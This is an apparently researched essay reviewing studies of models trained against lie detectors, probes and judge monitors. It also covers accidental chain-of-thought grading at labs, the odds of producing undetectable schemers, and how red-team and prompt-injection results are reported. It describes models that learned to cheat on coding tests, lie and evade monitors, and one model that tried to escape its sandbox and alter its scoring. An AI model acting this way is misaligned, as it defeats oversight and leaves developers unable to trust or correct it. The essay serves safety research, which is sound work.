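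How much the model could explore also made a difference. The researchers compared two training algorithms, GRPO and DPO. Under GRPO, the model wrote several answers to each question and the algorithm reinforced those that scored best. Under DPO, the model learned from one pair of prewritten answers per question and never tried an answer of its own. Models trained with DPO lied in under 25% of their answers at realistic catch rates, and in 15% with a detector that caught 82% of lies. Both algorithms had the same labelled examples to learn from, so the difference is most likely because GRPO let the model practise.

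The third factor was a penalty for moving away from an earlier, more honest version of the model. The training maximised

reward − *β* × *D*,

where *D* measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the earlier version, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. With a catch rate of about 70%, a large *β* brought lying close to zero, while a small one produced undetected lies in about 90% of answers. At a catch rate of about 90%, *β* mattered much less. A developer can't simply raise *β* as far as it likes, because the same penalty also holds back the changes that training is meant to produce, and developers of reasoning models have been using ever lower values.

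The exact thresholds come from one set of questions and from models that already had some honesty training. The detector read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could evade it only by changing its words. If a detector reads the trained model's own activity, the model could also evade it by changing that activity.

### Graded penalties, yes-or-no penalties and dropped attempts

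Wong and colleagues tested detectors of that kind and different ways of using their verdicts. They built three tasks in which Qwen3-4B learned to cheat without anyone instructing or preparing it to. The first was the coding task with the loophole. In the second, the model answered patients' questions and got half credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In the third, it wrote biographies and could raise its score by inventing details. They ran each setup with ten different random seeds. On the standard coding problems, every run without a monitor ended in cheating.

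The two types of monitor were a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a judge, which is a separate, much larger language model that reads its output. The probe was trained on examples of deception unrelated to the coding task. When either monitor imposed the standard 3-point penalty, most runs still ended in cheating.

The judge's error rates help explain its failure. In a test before training, it caught 67% of cheats and flagged 3.5% of honest solutions. When cheating started to spread, the model was solving about 35% of problems honestly. At those rates, a cheat earned 3.5 − 0.67 × 3, or about 1.5 points on average, and an honest attempt earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.035 × 3, or about 1.4. Cheating therefore already scored slightly higher, and any rise in the judge's miss rate would widen the gap. With an artificial monitor that was right 90% of the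 time, a cheat earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt earned 1.25.

The researchers then compared three ways of applying a verdict in the coding task.

| Method | Effect on an attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Graded penalty | Loses more points the more suspicious the monitor finds it | Less cheating, but more pressure to evade; at double weight with a probe, 40% of runs collapsed |
| Yes-or-no penalty | Loses a fixed number of points if flagged | Cheating usually survived the standard version; internal activity shifted away from what the probe detected |
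| Dropping | Has no influence on the update if flagged | No such shift with a probe, though some cheating remained; no benefit with a judge |

In the runs that collapsed, the model stopped trying to solve the problems and gave useless answers that the monitor did not flag. Wong and colleagues count this as evasion too. This collapse happened in only 12 of the study's 670 runs, mostly when a monitor's penalty dominated the score.

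The researchers measured a monitor's influence by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before cheating took hold. Stronger influence went with less cheating (a correlation of −0.65) and with a larger shift in the model's internal activity (a correlation of 0.24 in absolute value). The monitor's influence therefore accounts for about 42% of the variation in cheating but only about 6% of the variation in the shift (the squares of the correlations). The evidence that strong penalties suppress cheating is thus much better than the evidence that they worsen evasion, at least within the range the researchers tried. Weak penalties failed because the model kept cheating and accepted an occasional loss of points, so it had no need to evade the monitor.

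The example of the 16 solutions suggests why dropping flagged solutions works differently. If the update leaves out the three flagged cheats, it doesn't push the model away from them, so the model gets no direct comparison between a cheat that failed and one that succeeded. But the missed cheat still scores 3.5 and gets a positive advantage, so the model can learn to cheat in whatever way the probe already misses, with less pressure to change how it represents cheating internally.

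Discarding the attempts a monitor flags can fail to prevent cheating even when the monitor's verdicts are perfect. In one test, the researchers used correct labels to remove every successful cheat from the training, yet cheating still emerged in four of ten runs. Some of the remaining solutions contained a failed attempt to cheat, and others contained an unnecessary attempt alongside correct code. Neither kind met the researchers' definition of cheating, so both stayed in the training, and the second kind earned full marks. The model learned to cheat from these attempts, although it was never rewarded for a successful cheat.

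Probes trained on the task itself did better. When the researchers trained a probe on cheats from three earlier coding runs and then repeated those runs with the probe in place, no cheating emerged. The probe also suppressed cheating in runs with new seeds, but in those runs the model's internal activity shifted about as far as it had with the original probe. A developer who tracked only the rate of cheating would have missed the damage to the monitor.

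Wong and colleagues applied these lessons together in the other two tasks. They made the monitors flag more readily, used a stronger judge, and dropped the attempts that the probe flagged. They also replaced some of the hardest problems with easier ones, to give honest work more chance of earning a reward. In the medical task, these changes reduced wrongful agreement to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the improved judge cut the rate of cheating by 86 percentage points, compared with only 9 for the improved probe. That probe caught 68% of the fabrications in the researchers' prepared examples, but about 30% of those that emerged in training.

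The drop from 68% to 30% also matters for red teams. A monitor that does well on staged misbehaviour may do badly on misbehaviour that a model learns in training, because the two can look different. Zhou and Tao cite a similar finding by Li and colleagues (2026), that monitors trained on cheats produced on request can miss those that reinforcement learning produces. A red team that writes its attacks from instructions gets more practice against the monitor than a deployed model does, but it may never try the kind of behaviour that the model's training favoured.

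### Monitors that played no part in training

If evasion worked only against the monitor used in training, a developer could solve the problem by deploying a different one. Wong and colleagues tested this on the first three coding runs trained against their main judge, whose accuracy fell by 43% over those runs. They then gave the outputs to three judges that came from other developers and had no part in the training. Accuracy fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1, roughly three-quarters of the main judge's loss.

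With three runs, the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for GLM 5.1, for example, is 12% to 48%. All the judges also worked from the same instructions, so the wording may have given them a shared weakness. The researchers suggest that stronger judges or better instructions might have improved the results.

Part of the loss in accuracy may also come from a higher share of cheats among the outputs. The comparison test before training mixed honest solutions with cheats, and every judge was better at clearing honest solutions than at catching cheats. By the end of a run where cheating has taken over, most outputs are cheats, so accuracy falls even if the judge is as good at catching them as before. If the outputs had all been cheats and no harder to catch, accuracy would have fallen by 18 points for the main judge and for GLM 5.1, but by only 5 for Kimi K2.5 and 3 for DeepSeek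 V4 Flash. For Kimi and DeepSeek, most of the fall probably comes from the model evading a monitor it wasn't trained against.

Zhou and Tao cite similar findings for probes. Studies by Gupta and Jenner (2025) and McGuinness and colleagues (2025) found that models can keep misbehaving while evading a probe, and that the evasion can generalise to unfamiliar probes. Replacing a monitor after training still helps, but the new one should have different instructions and use a different kind of evidence. Wong and colleagues used several judges in turn as the training monitor. All of them did similarly well in the test before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy. Letting a judge reason before its verdict helped one model and hurt another.

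### Harmful acts too rare to get a verdict

These experiments fall well short of showing that a scheming model would learn to evade its monitor in training. The models were small, with one to eight billion parameters, and their behavior can be explained without hidden goals. A larger model might find subtler ways to cheat, but Cundy and Gleave found that lie detectors worked better on larger models. They saw no clear effect of size on how much the trained models lied.

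A bigger obstacle is that a scheming model might almost never attempt its most serious acts. The models in these studies cheated thousands of times, so training could use thousands of verdicts. If a scheming model had a one in a million chance of committing such an act on each attempt, a run of 102,400 attempts would have about a 90% chance of never including it. The monitor would then give no verdict on the act, and the update would contain no direct information about how to hide it. A developer that trained on 100 million attempts would expect about a hundred instances, but they would be scattered among the ordinary attempts.

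A model that held back in training to avoid exposure would make even fewer attempts, and would get no practice at the act it was avoiding, however long training lasted. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reasoning the model never uses in training might weaken or disappear. A schemer needs some way of deciding when to stop behaving well. If that decision never comes up in training, the model might end up pursuing only whatever training favours.

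Cheating can also raise a model's score, which sabotage usually can't. In the coding task, a cheat that escaped the monitor earned full marks on problems the model mostly couldn't solve. Suppose instead that a model solves a problem correctly and adds a harmful action to its code. It scores 0.5 if the monitor flags the action and 3.5 if the monitor misses it, the same as it would have scored without the action. The harmful action can only lower the average score, so training should make it rarer as long as the monitor sometimes catches it. Harmful attempts that the monitor misses still score higher than those it flags, so the remaining attempts could become harder to catch, but the model would have fewer and fewer of them to learn from.

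The counter-argument is that habits can generalise from common behaviour to rare behaviour. Wong and colleagues cite work by Denison and colleagues (2024), in which models went from simple cheats to more complex ones, and by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which models that learned to cheat became more broadly misaligned. Zhou and Tao cite a finding by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) that when supervising a model's outputs leads it to obscure its reasoning, the reasoning can stay obscured on other tasks. If a model learned from everyday cheating to leave out whatever alarms a reviewer, it might do the same on the one occasion when it attempted something serious. The four runs in which cheating spread without any cheat being rewarded show that verdicts on some acts can make a related act common.

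In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, a model learned to evade a monitor for misbehaviour it had never attempted. The monitor was a probe set to flag very readily, and at the start it flagged about 60% of the model's solutions. The model never cheated, so every flag was a false alarm. The penalties for these flags gradually shifted the model's internal activity until the probe flagged almost nothing. When the researchers then tested the probe on cheats that other runs had produced, its catch rate had fallen from 89% to 48%.

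This was a single run, and it doesn't show that the model would have cheated if it had the chance. The effect also depends on the type of monitor. A probe reads the internal activity of the model in training, so its readings can change even when the text the model reads stays the same. A judge that rereads the same saved text after the model's training would give the same verdict as before, apart from chance variation. Training on verdicts about common behaviour could make a judge worse at catching a rare act only by changing how the model would carry out or describe that act.

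A developer can check for the first kind of damage without waiting for a rare act to occur. It can keep a set of examples of known misbehaviour out of training, run them through the model before and after each training stage, and compare how often the probe catches them. The second kind is harder to measure because the developer has to get the trained model to attempt the act itself, and a model following a tester's instructions may not do it the way it would on its own.

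## How much monitor feedback do developers let into training?

During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts. The grader may be a program that runs tests or a language model that reads and judges each attempt. Anything the grader reads can affect the score and so shape the model. A developer who wants a monitor to stay reliable therefore has to control what the grader reads.

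OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. One of its early guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that the model doesn't learn to evade the monitors that read it.

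This rule blocks only one kind of feedback. The same guidelines recommend penalising models that try to exploit their test environments, so judgments of a model's actions still affect training. Such judgments are a standard part of training. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* gives the example of Anthropic's original constitutional AI method, in which a reward model scores answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Developers therefore deliberately train on a great deal of feedback on outputs. Drori and colleagues found that this kind of feedback can obscure the reasoning too, so hiding the chain of thought from graders only partly protects it.

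Anthropic's position has been less clear. When it trained Claude Opus 4, it seems not to have decided whether to keep the reasoning away from graders, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought). It has reported later exposures as accidents, which implies that it now wants to keep the reasoning from them. Google DeepMind appears to have published no rule. The title of one of its papers, listed in the essay on monitors, is a question about when developers can safely optimise the chain of thought, so its researchers seem to regard the matter as open. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who included researchers from all three companies, recommended only that developers consider how their decisions affect monitoring.

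### Accidental grading at OpenAI

OpenAI's training has not always met its standard. The company built a system that automatically detects when graders can see the chain of thought, ran it on past training runs, and found that graders had been able to see it for some recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's account of the problem. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. It's unclear whether that is 1.5% of all the model's reinforcement learning or of one part, and Redwood assumed the larger amount.

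OpenAI looked for lasting damage in three ways. First, it compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. Second, it tracked monitorability, a measure of how well a monitor can predict an agent's behaviour, and the score stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Third, it ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought. All but one of these involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change.

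Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the exposure probably did little harm. It estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that news of the grading would otherwise have caused. Its remaining doubts are about effects too small for these tests to find. If two graders that can't see the reasoning already disagree on 3% of attempts, comparing them with a grader that can see it doesn't rule out that the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. Redwood guesses that the whole run may have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, 1% of the affected 1.5% would still be 1.5 billion tokens, which may be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability.

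Redwood describes a case that would fit all of OpenAI's evidence. In this case, the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 15 in every million attempts overall (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake), and the grader lowers the score only in those attempts. Over a long run, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same. Redwood thinks it plausible but unlikely (perhaps 3%) that the grading suppressed signs of misalignment this way.

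Even then, a monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, because the model would still write down the reasoning it used to carry them out. The developer would mainly lose an early warning that the model had such goals. OpenAI's experiments don't settle this, because they measured other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and training may change some properties of a chain of thought much faster than others.

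Redwood suggests measuring the effect directly, by dividing the average difference that access to the reasoning makes to the score by the standard deviation of the scores. If the result is 1/10,000, Redwood expects *N* attempts to change the chain of thought about as much as *N*/10,000 attempts scored only on the chain of thought. By that rule, a billion attempts would have the effect of 100,000 scored only on the chain of thought, which is about as many attempts as Wong and colleagues used in a whole training run. The rule is only an estimate, though Redwood knows of no strong evidence against it.

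The size of the run is commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't do this calculation. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing its account. Redwood still says the account would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking its evidence.

Outside evaluators may soon be able to check more of what happens in training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will assess, among other claims, the claim that training did not reward subversion. It will have access to selected training data and to records of interventions in training. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

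### The errors at Anthropic and what it takes to find them

Anthropic has disclosed larger exposures. A technical error let graders see the chain of thought in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to an Anthropic passage quoted in a reader's comment on Redwood's post, the error affected only operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and technology tasks. An earlier error exposed less than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training, where they may have had more influence on the finished model.

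Redwood Research thinks that somebody could have found the 8% error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of what the graders received. At that rate, a sample of 100 would have a 99.98% chance of including at least one exposed episode. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5%, the chance would be 78%, but at 0.01% it would be only 1%. A more sensitive test is to change the chain of thought, leave the rest of the attempt alone, and see whether the score changes by more than its usual random variation. A computer can repeat this across many environments, the tasks and scoring rules that make up the training. Redwood estimates that setting up a process to catch most faulty environments before training would take about two person-weeks.

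The same post, written before OpenAI's disclosure, praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its graders from seeing the chain of thought. Redwood based this on what it had heard about OpenAI's efforts and on how openly OpenAI's models described their plans to misbehave, and neither could reveal an error in 1.5% of attempts. A developer's stated policy is therefore weak evidence about what its graders saw, unless the developer also runs an automatic check.

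These accidents also shouldn't be blamed for everything missing from a model's reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their thinking than OpenAI's, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimised the chain of thought. He guesses that the accidental exposures aren't the main cause, and thinks that the models don't separate their reasoning clearly from their answers, so training on the answers also changes the reasoning.

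### Feedback without a penalty

Monitors can influence a model even if no grader uses their verdicts. In the simplest case, developers leave flagged examples out of the training data. As with the attempts that Wong and colleagues dropped, the model can still learn from whatever the monitor misses. If 1,000 examples in a million show a harmful habit and the monitor misses 17% of them, the model still trains on 170 of them.

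In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind report that this kind of filtering often works surprisingly badly in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where a model learns to imitate example answers. They studied traits that included confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. Both came largely from the "teacher", the earlier model that had written the answers. For some small sets of questions, replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed the traits, but dropping the questions from the training data didn't. They don't yet know which features of the remaining data carry the traits.

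Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones. A new model could pick up an older model's habit of leaving things out of its reasoning, even if the new model's own graders never saw a chain of thought. Redwood therefore thinks that activists and company staff could focus too much on direct grading of chains of thought and neglect other causes like this one.

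Developers also use monitors to decide which version of a model to keep. OpenAI runs its monitors on frontier training runs, and its guidelines recommend an alert that can pause a run automatically. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in the training of Claude Mythos Preview and rolled the training back three days, according to @IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluations of monitorability during training and a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from research to internal use to release.

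These decisions convey much less information than a penalty does. Choosing one of eight versions conveys at most three bits, while a yes-or-no verdict on each of 102,400 attempts can convey up to 102,400 bits. Choosing between versions can't teach a model a detailed method of evasion that none of them already had. But if one of the eight misbehaves in ways the monitor misses, the developer is more likely to keep it because its record looks clean. Repairing a faulty environment avoids this problem because it removes the opportunity to cheat, whether or not the monitor would have caught it.

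Misbehaviour in real use can also influence training. When OpenAI improved its long-running model's results on evaluations built from the model's earlier failures, the model also behaved more safely in production. This is good evidence that the changes helped with the kinds of failure people had noticed, but weaker evidence about failures nobody noticed. In a comment on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra findings, reproduced in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Marcus Williams warned that misalignment might become harder to detect "as we cut down on visible forms of it".

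### What happens when training removes the schemers a monitor catches

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* turns this worry into a calculation. Suppose a developer's way of training has a 70% chance of producing an aligned model (one that behaves as intended and does not deceive), a 20% chance of producing a schemer that the monitor catches, and a 10% chance of producing a schemer that it misses. The developer trains against the monitor until it flags nothing. If this eliminates the detectable schemers and changes nothing else, the other two outcomes keep their ratio of seven to one:

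aligned: 0.70 / 0.80 = 87.5%

schemer the monitor misses: 0.10 / 0.80 = 12.5%.

An aligned model has become more likely, but so has the most dangerous outcome. The post concludes that, on this assumption, a developer worried about catastrophe should almost never train against a monitor for scheming.

That conclusion depends on how much harm a detectable schemer would do. Training replaces the detectable schemer with a model that has a 12.5% chance of being a schemer the monitor misses. This lowers expected harm if a detectable schemer would do more than 12.5% of the harm an undetectable one would. The harm may well be below that level if the monitor blocks actions before they happen, but a detectable schemer could do serious damage before anyone stopped it if its work is only reviewed once finished.

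A developer who never penalises scheming can still end up with the same odds. A commenter on the post points out that discarding a model caught scheming and starting again is close to a perfect filter if the new attempt is independent of the old one. With these numbers, the developer would need 1.25 attempts on average to get a model that passes, and that model would have a 12.5% chance of being a schemer the monitor misses.

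Attempts that use the same method are unlikely to be independent, however. Suppose the developer can't tell whether its method is good or bad. A good method produces an aligned model 94% of the time, a detectable schemer 4% of the time and an undetectable one 2% of the time. For a bad method, the figures are 46%, 36% and 18%. If both are equally likely, the averages are again 70%, 20% and 10%. But once the monitor has caught one schemer, there is a 90% chance that the method is bad. If the developer tries again with the same method and the next model passes, the chance that it is an undetectable schemer is 24%, almost twice what it was before. A developer that catches a schemer should therefore find out what went wrong before it starts again.

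### Does training make alignment itself likelier?

The filter calculation assumes that training leaves the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers unchanged. Training on caught cases might raise this ratio, because a model repeatedly trained to be honest might become more honest in general, including where the monitor can't detect dishonesty. The post represents this effect with a generalisation coefficient *R*, the factor by which training multiplies the ratio. The table shows the results for the same starting point.

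| Effect of training | *R* | Aligned | Schemer the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours undetectable schemers | 0.5 | 77.8% | 22.2% |
| Favours neither | 1 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Just offsets the filter | 1.29 | 90% | 10% |
| Favours aligned models | 2 | 93.3% | 6.7% |

To keep the chance of an undetectable schemer from rising, *R* must be at least

1 + (chance of a detectable schemer / chance of an aligned model).

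Here that is 1 + 0.20/0.70, or about 1.29. If the starting chances were 30% aligned, 60% detectable and 10% undetectable, *R* would have to be at least 3. The more schemers a monitor catches across different versions of a model, the more training has to favour alignment to be worth the risk. Many caught examples from a single version are less worrying and may help training by showing the unwanted behaviour in more varied forms.

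Some experiments suggest that good behaviour generalises. During a model's ordinary reinforcement learning, OpenAI researchers included a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's wellbeing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks for deception, reward hacking and other problems. Training on health conversations alone improved results outside health. The trained model also resisted adversarial prompts and harmful further training better than the original.

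This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure *R*. A schemer that recognised the benchmarks could improve on them too, so better scores can't distinguish an aligned model from a schemer that the tests miss. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that a model can do the right thing for the wrong reason. It cites a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. A model that behaves well only to please its grader should behave differently when its beliefs about the grader change, so researchers can test for this motive by changing those beliefs.

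An Anthropic experiment shows why the difference matters. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on some of the company's worst training environments. @IT reports that they used 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat, and that in simulations the resulting model tried to escape its sandbox and alter its own scoring. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it still did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It did some harmful things it had otherwise refused to do, but only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to find.

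In the experiment, cheating spread from graded tasks to other graded tasks, but seldom any further. If good behaviour spreads in the same way, penalising what a monitor catches could produce a model that behaves well when it expects a grade and otherwise keeps its old inclinations. *R* would then be close to 1, or below it. But the experiment trained bad behaviour into a model, and nobody has shown that training it out follows the same pattern. OpenAI found that training on one subject improved behaviour on others, which suggests that good behaviour may spread more widely.

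Researchers may soon be able to replace some of this guesswork with measurements. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. A developer could use it to see whether a penalty was making misbehaviour rarer or mainly changing its form, at least for traits the developer can detect independently.

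### Which monitors to keep out of training

Opponents of training against monitors have a second argument, which doesn't depend on *R*. Developers also use monitors to measure how a model behaves, and training against a monitor makes that measurement unreliable. One reader of the post on scheming monitors makes this the main objection, adding that companies have an incentive to claim success and are hard to prove wrong once the most obvious measurement shows no problem. The post's author replies that training can be reasonable for failures that are frequent and do little harm individually, such as a model deliberately doing poor work, because seeing the same failure again teaches the developer little and removing it makes the model more useful for safety research.

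That reply is persuasive for common, minor failures, where the developer has plenty of cases to check whether the behaviour has really stopped. It is much less persuasive for rare, serious failures. A developer may have only a few examples of attempted sabotage, and may need them to study why the model did it or to persuade others that the danger is real.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes people on both sides. In a 2025 essay, thezvi argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the methods they use to find out what the model is up to. Neel Nanda answers that all training optimises for an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for a model's internal activity. He thinks the answer depends on facts researchers don't yet know. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*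 itself leans towards using more such signals in training, but would reserve some for evaluation.

Keeping a monitor out of training can preserve its value as evidence. The developer whose filtered model has a 12.5% chance of being an undetectable schemer might add a new monitor that would flag 60% of those schemers and no aligned models. If the new monitor flags nothing, the chance falls to 0.05/0.925, or 5.4%. But training against the new monitor as well might merely have turned the schemers it could catch into schemers that neither monitor could. In that case, neither monitor would flag the model, and the chance would still be 12.5%.

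The reserved monitor has to fail in different ways from the training monitor, and Wong and colleagues' results suggest that a second language model with the same instructions may add little. Researchers could estimate *R* by training against some monitors and evaluating with others, but the reader who objected to training doubts that they have enough independent monitors to do this yet.

A reserved monitor also gradually becomes less useful as an independent check when the developer acts on its results. A developer who keeps changing the training until the monitor flags nothing is training against it by hand. The developer can slow this down by consulting the monitor only at a few planned points and giving the training team a pass or fail instead of the flagged examples, much as Dwork and colleagues protected a reused holdout set. The team then has less information for finding the cause of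 a failure.

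## How should the result of a practised red team be reported?

Machine-learning researchers were debating what an attacker should be allowed to know and do years before developers had AI agents to monitor. They were studying adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system err, such as an image altered so that a classifier mislabels it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defence to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, including any limit on queries to the system. They warn that without this statement, a claim of security is often either impossible or trivial to refute. They advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works and is "infinitely thorough", taking as long as the best attack requires.

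In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask researchers to justify each set of rules with at least one realistic example. In one of their own examples, a social media site bans a user who tries to upload a prohibited image. If the site bans the user at the first attempt, it may be reasonable to assume that an attacker gets few queries. They also quote an earlier warning that a test that gives the attacker too much information may be "overly pessimistic".

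The two papers share an author, Ian Goodfellow, and conflict less than they seem to. The thorough attacker in Carlini and colleagues' paper mostly runs computations on a copy of the defence, and they point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. A deployed model has no copy of its monitor, and each query is a real action that may end its run. A developer can therefore justify limiting the attacker's queries even if it can't justify limiting its thinking. But a low query limit doesn't guarantee safety. Gilmer and colleagues tried a crude attack on a leading image classifier of the time, without access to its internals, and needed a median of six queries to cause an error.

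### From one success rate to several

Most recent work on reporting concerns outsiders who attack a model, often by prompt injection, rather than models that try to get past a monitor, but the reporting problems are much the same. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on an agent built on a Claude model from October 2024. When the testers made five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. They were repeating the attacks, so the gain came from extra tries, not learning. In a separate experiment, a red team developed attacks on some tasks and then used them on tasks it had held back. Its best attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. This gain came from preparation, with no practice on the scored tasks.

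Developers now often publish attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and over 99% with a hundred. The shortfall suggests that some targets fail quickly while others resist almost indefinitely. Attacks on a newer model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, according to figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

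The setting can matter even more than the number of attempts, so averaging results across settings can be misleading. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. For cyber misuse and several other kinds of harm, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could succeed in most scenarios. The search explores many unproductive routes by design, so a low success rate per attempt is weak evidence that a determined attacker will fail.

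Several papers recommend ways to make such figures harder to misread. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing before the test which numbers of attempts to report, then publishing the results for all of them, so that evaluators can't pick a favourable one afterwards. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting the number of separate searches and the rule for stopping them, and distinguishing the scoring that guides an attack from the scoring of the final result. It also recommends a control in which the tester repeats the original, undisguised request as many times as the attacker tries. For a monitor, the equivalent would be to repeat a harmful action with no attempt to hide it, which would show how many misses come from the monitor's ordinary errors and how many from the attacker's skill.

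The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a step-by-step plan for evaluation. Its later paper, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, works through an example of putting the results into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In a safety case, a success rate is only one piece of evidence, and the developer must also explain why the tested attacker resembles the real one.

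### What four kinds of result can bound

The worst result after unlimited practice comes closest to an upper limit on the risk from any attacker, provided the red team is at least as capable as the model and searches thoroughly. No team has unlimited time, so Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the length of the search and checking that attacks don't succeed more often. Even then, the team may be trying the wrong kinds of attack. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported. Carlini and colleagues therefore also advise trying a new attack on a deliberately broken system. A developer could plant a known flaw in a copy of its monitor and see how long the red team takes to find it. If the team can't find the flaw in 1,000 trials, a failed search of the real monitor is poor evidence that the monitor is sound.

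This kind of result takes a lot of work to keep up to date, because the developer has to repeat the search after every important change to the monitor. The developer also learns little from it about how hard a flaw was to find, and almost every system fails with enough searching. In a public competition that CAISI helped analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and beat each of 13 models at least once, so knowing that a model was beaten can't help anyone choose between the 13.

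Reporting a result at each of several feedback budgets shows how quickly the attacker improves with practice. A budget is the number of trials the attacker gets, with a stated kind of feedback, before the attempt that counts. Each result bounds the risk from attackers who have had no more practice than that, again provided the red team is capable enough. The definition has to include the kind of feedback because an attacker can learn more from ten detailed scores than from ten bare verdicts. The number of trials doesn't reflect what a model already knows, so a model with relevant knowledge but no trials may need to be treated as if it had a larger budget.

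Measuring several budgets takes less work than it might seem. One search of 1,000 trials gives only one example of what an attacker can do with ten, which may be lucky, but the developer can use another 1,000 trials to run a hundred separate ten-trial searches and average the results. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* adds that the same number of attempts can require different amounts of computation, so evaluators should count other computation separately. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) proposes measuring how much effort an attacker needs for its first success within a fixed budget, which would show a developer which flaws in a monitor are easiest to find.

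Testing on a monitor the red team never practised against measures how much of the attacker's advantage survives a change of monitor. This is useful if a developer replaces its monitors regularly or deploys a different monitor from the one it used in training. The result is a lower bound on how well an attacker could do after practising on the new monitor, because that attacker could at least reuse the old attacks. The test can miss weaknesses that only the new monitor has, and it can mislead if the two monitors in the test differ more than the developer's old and new ones will. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, judges not used in training lost about three-quarters as much accuracy as the training judge did.

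The test's main requirement is a second monitor that nobody has yet used for practice. The test also checks the red team's work. Attacks prepared on another monitor should work less well against the target than attacks practised on the target itself. If they work better, the team probably did a poor job of searching for attacks on the target.

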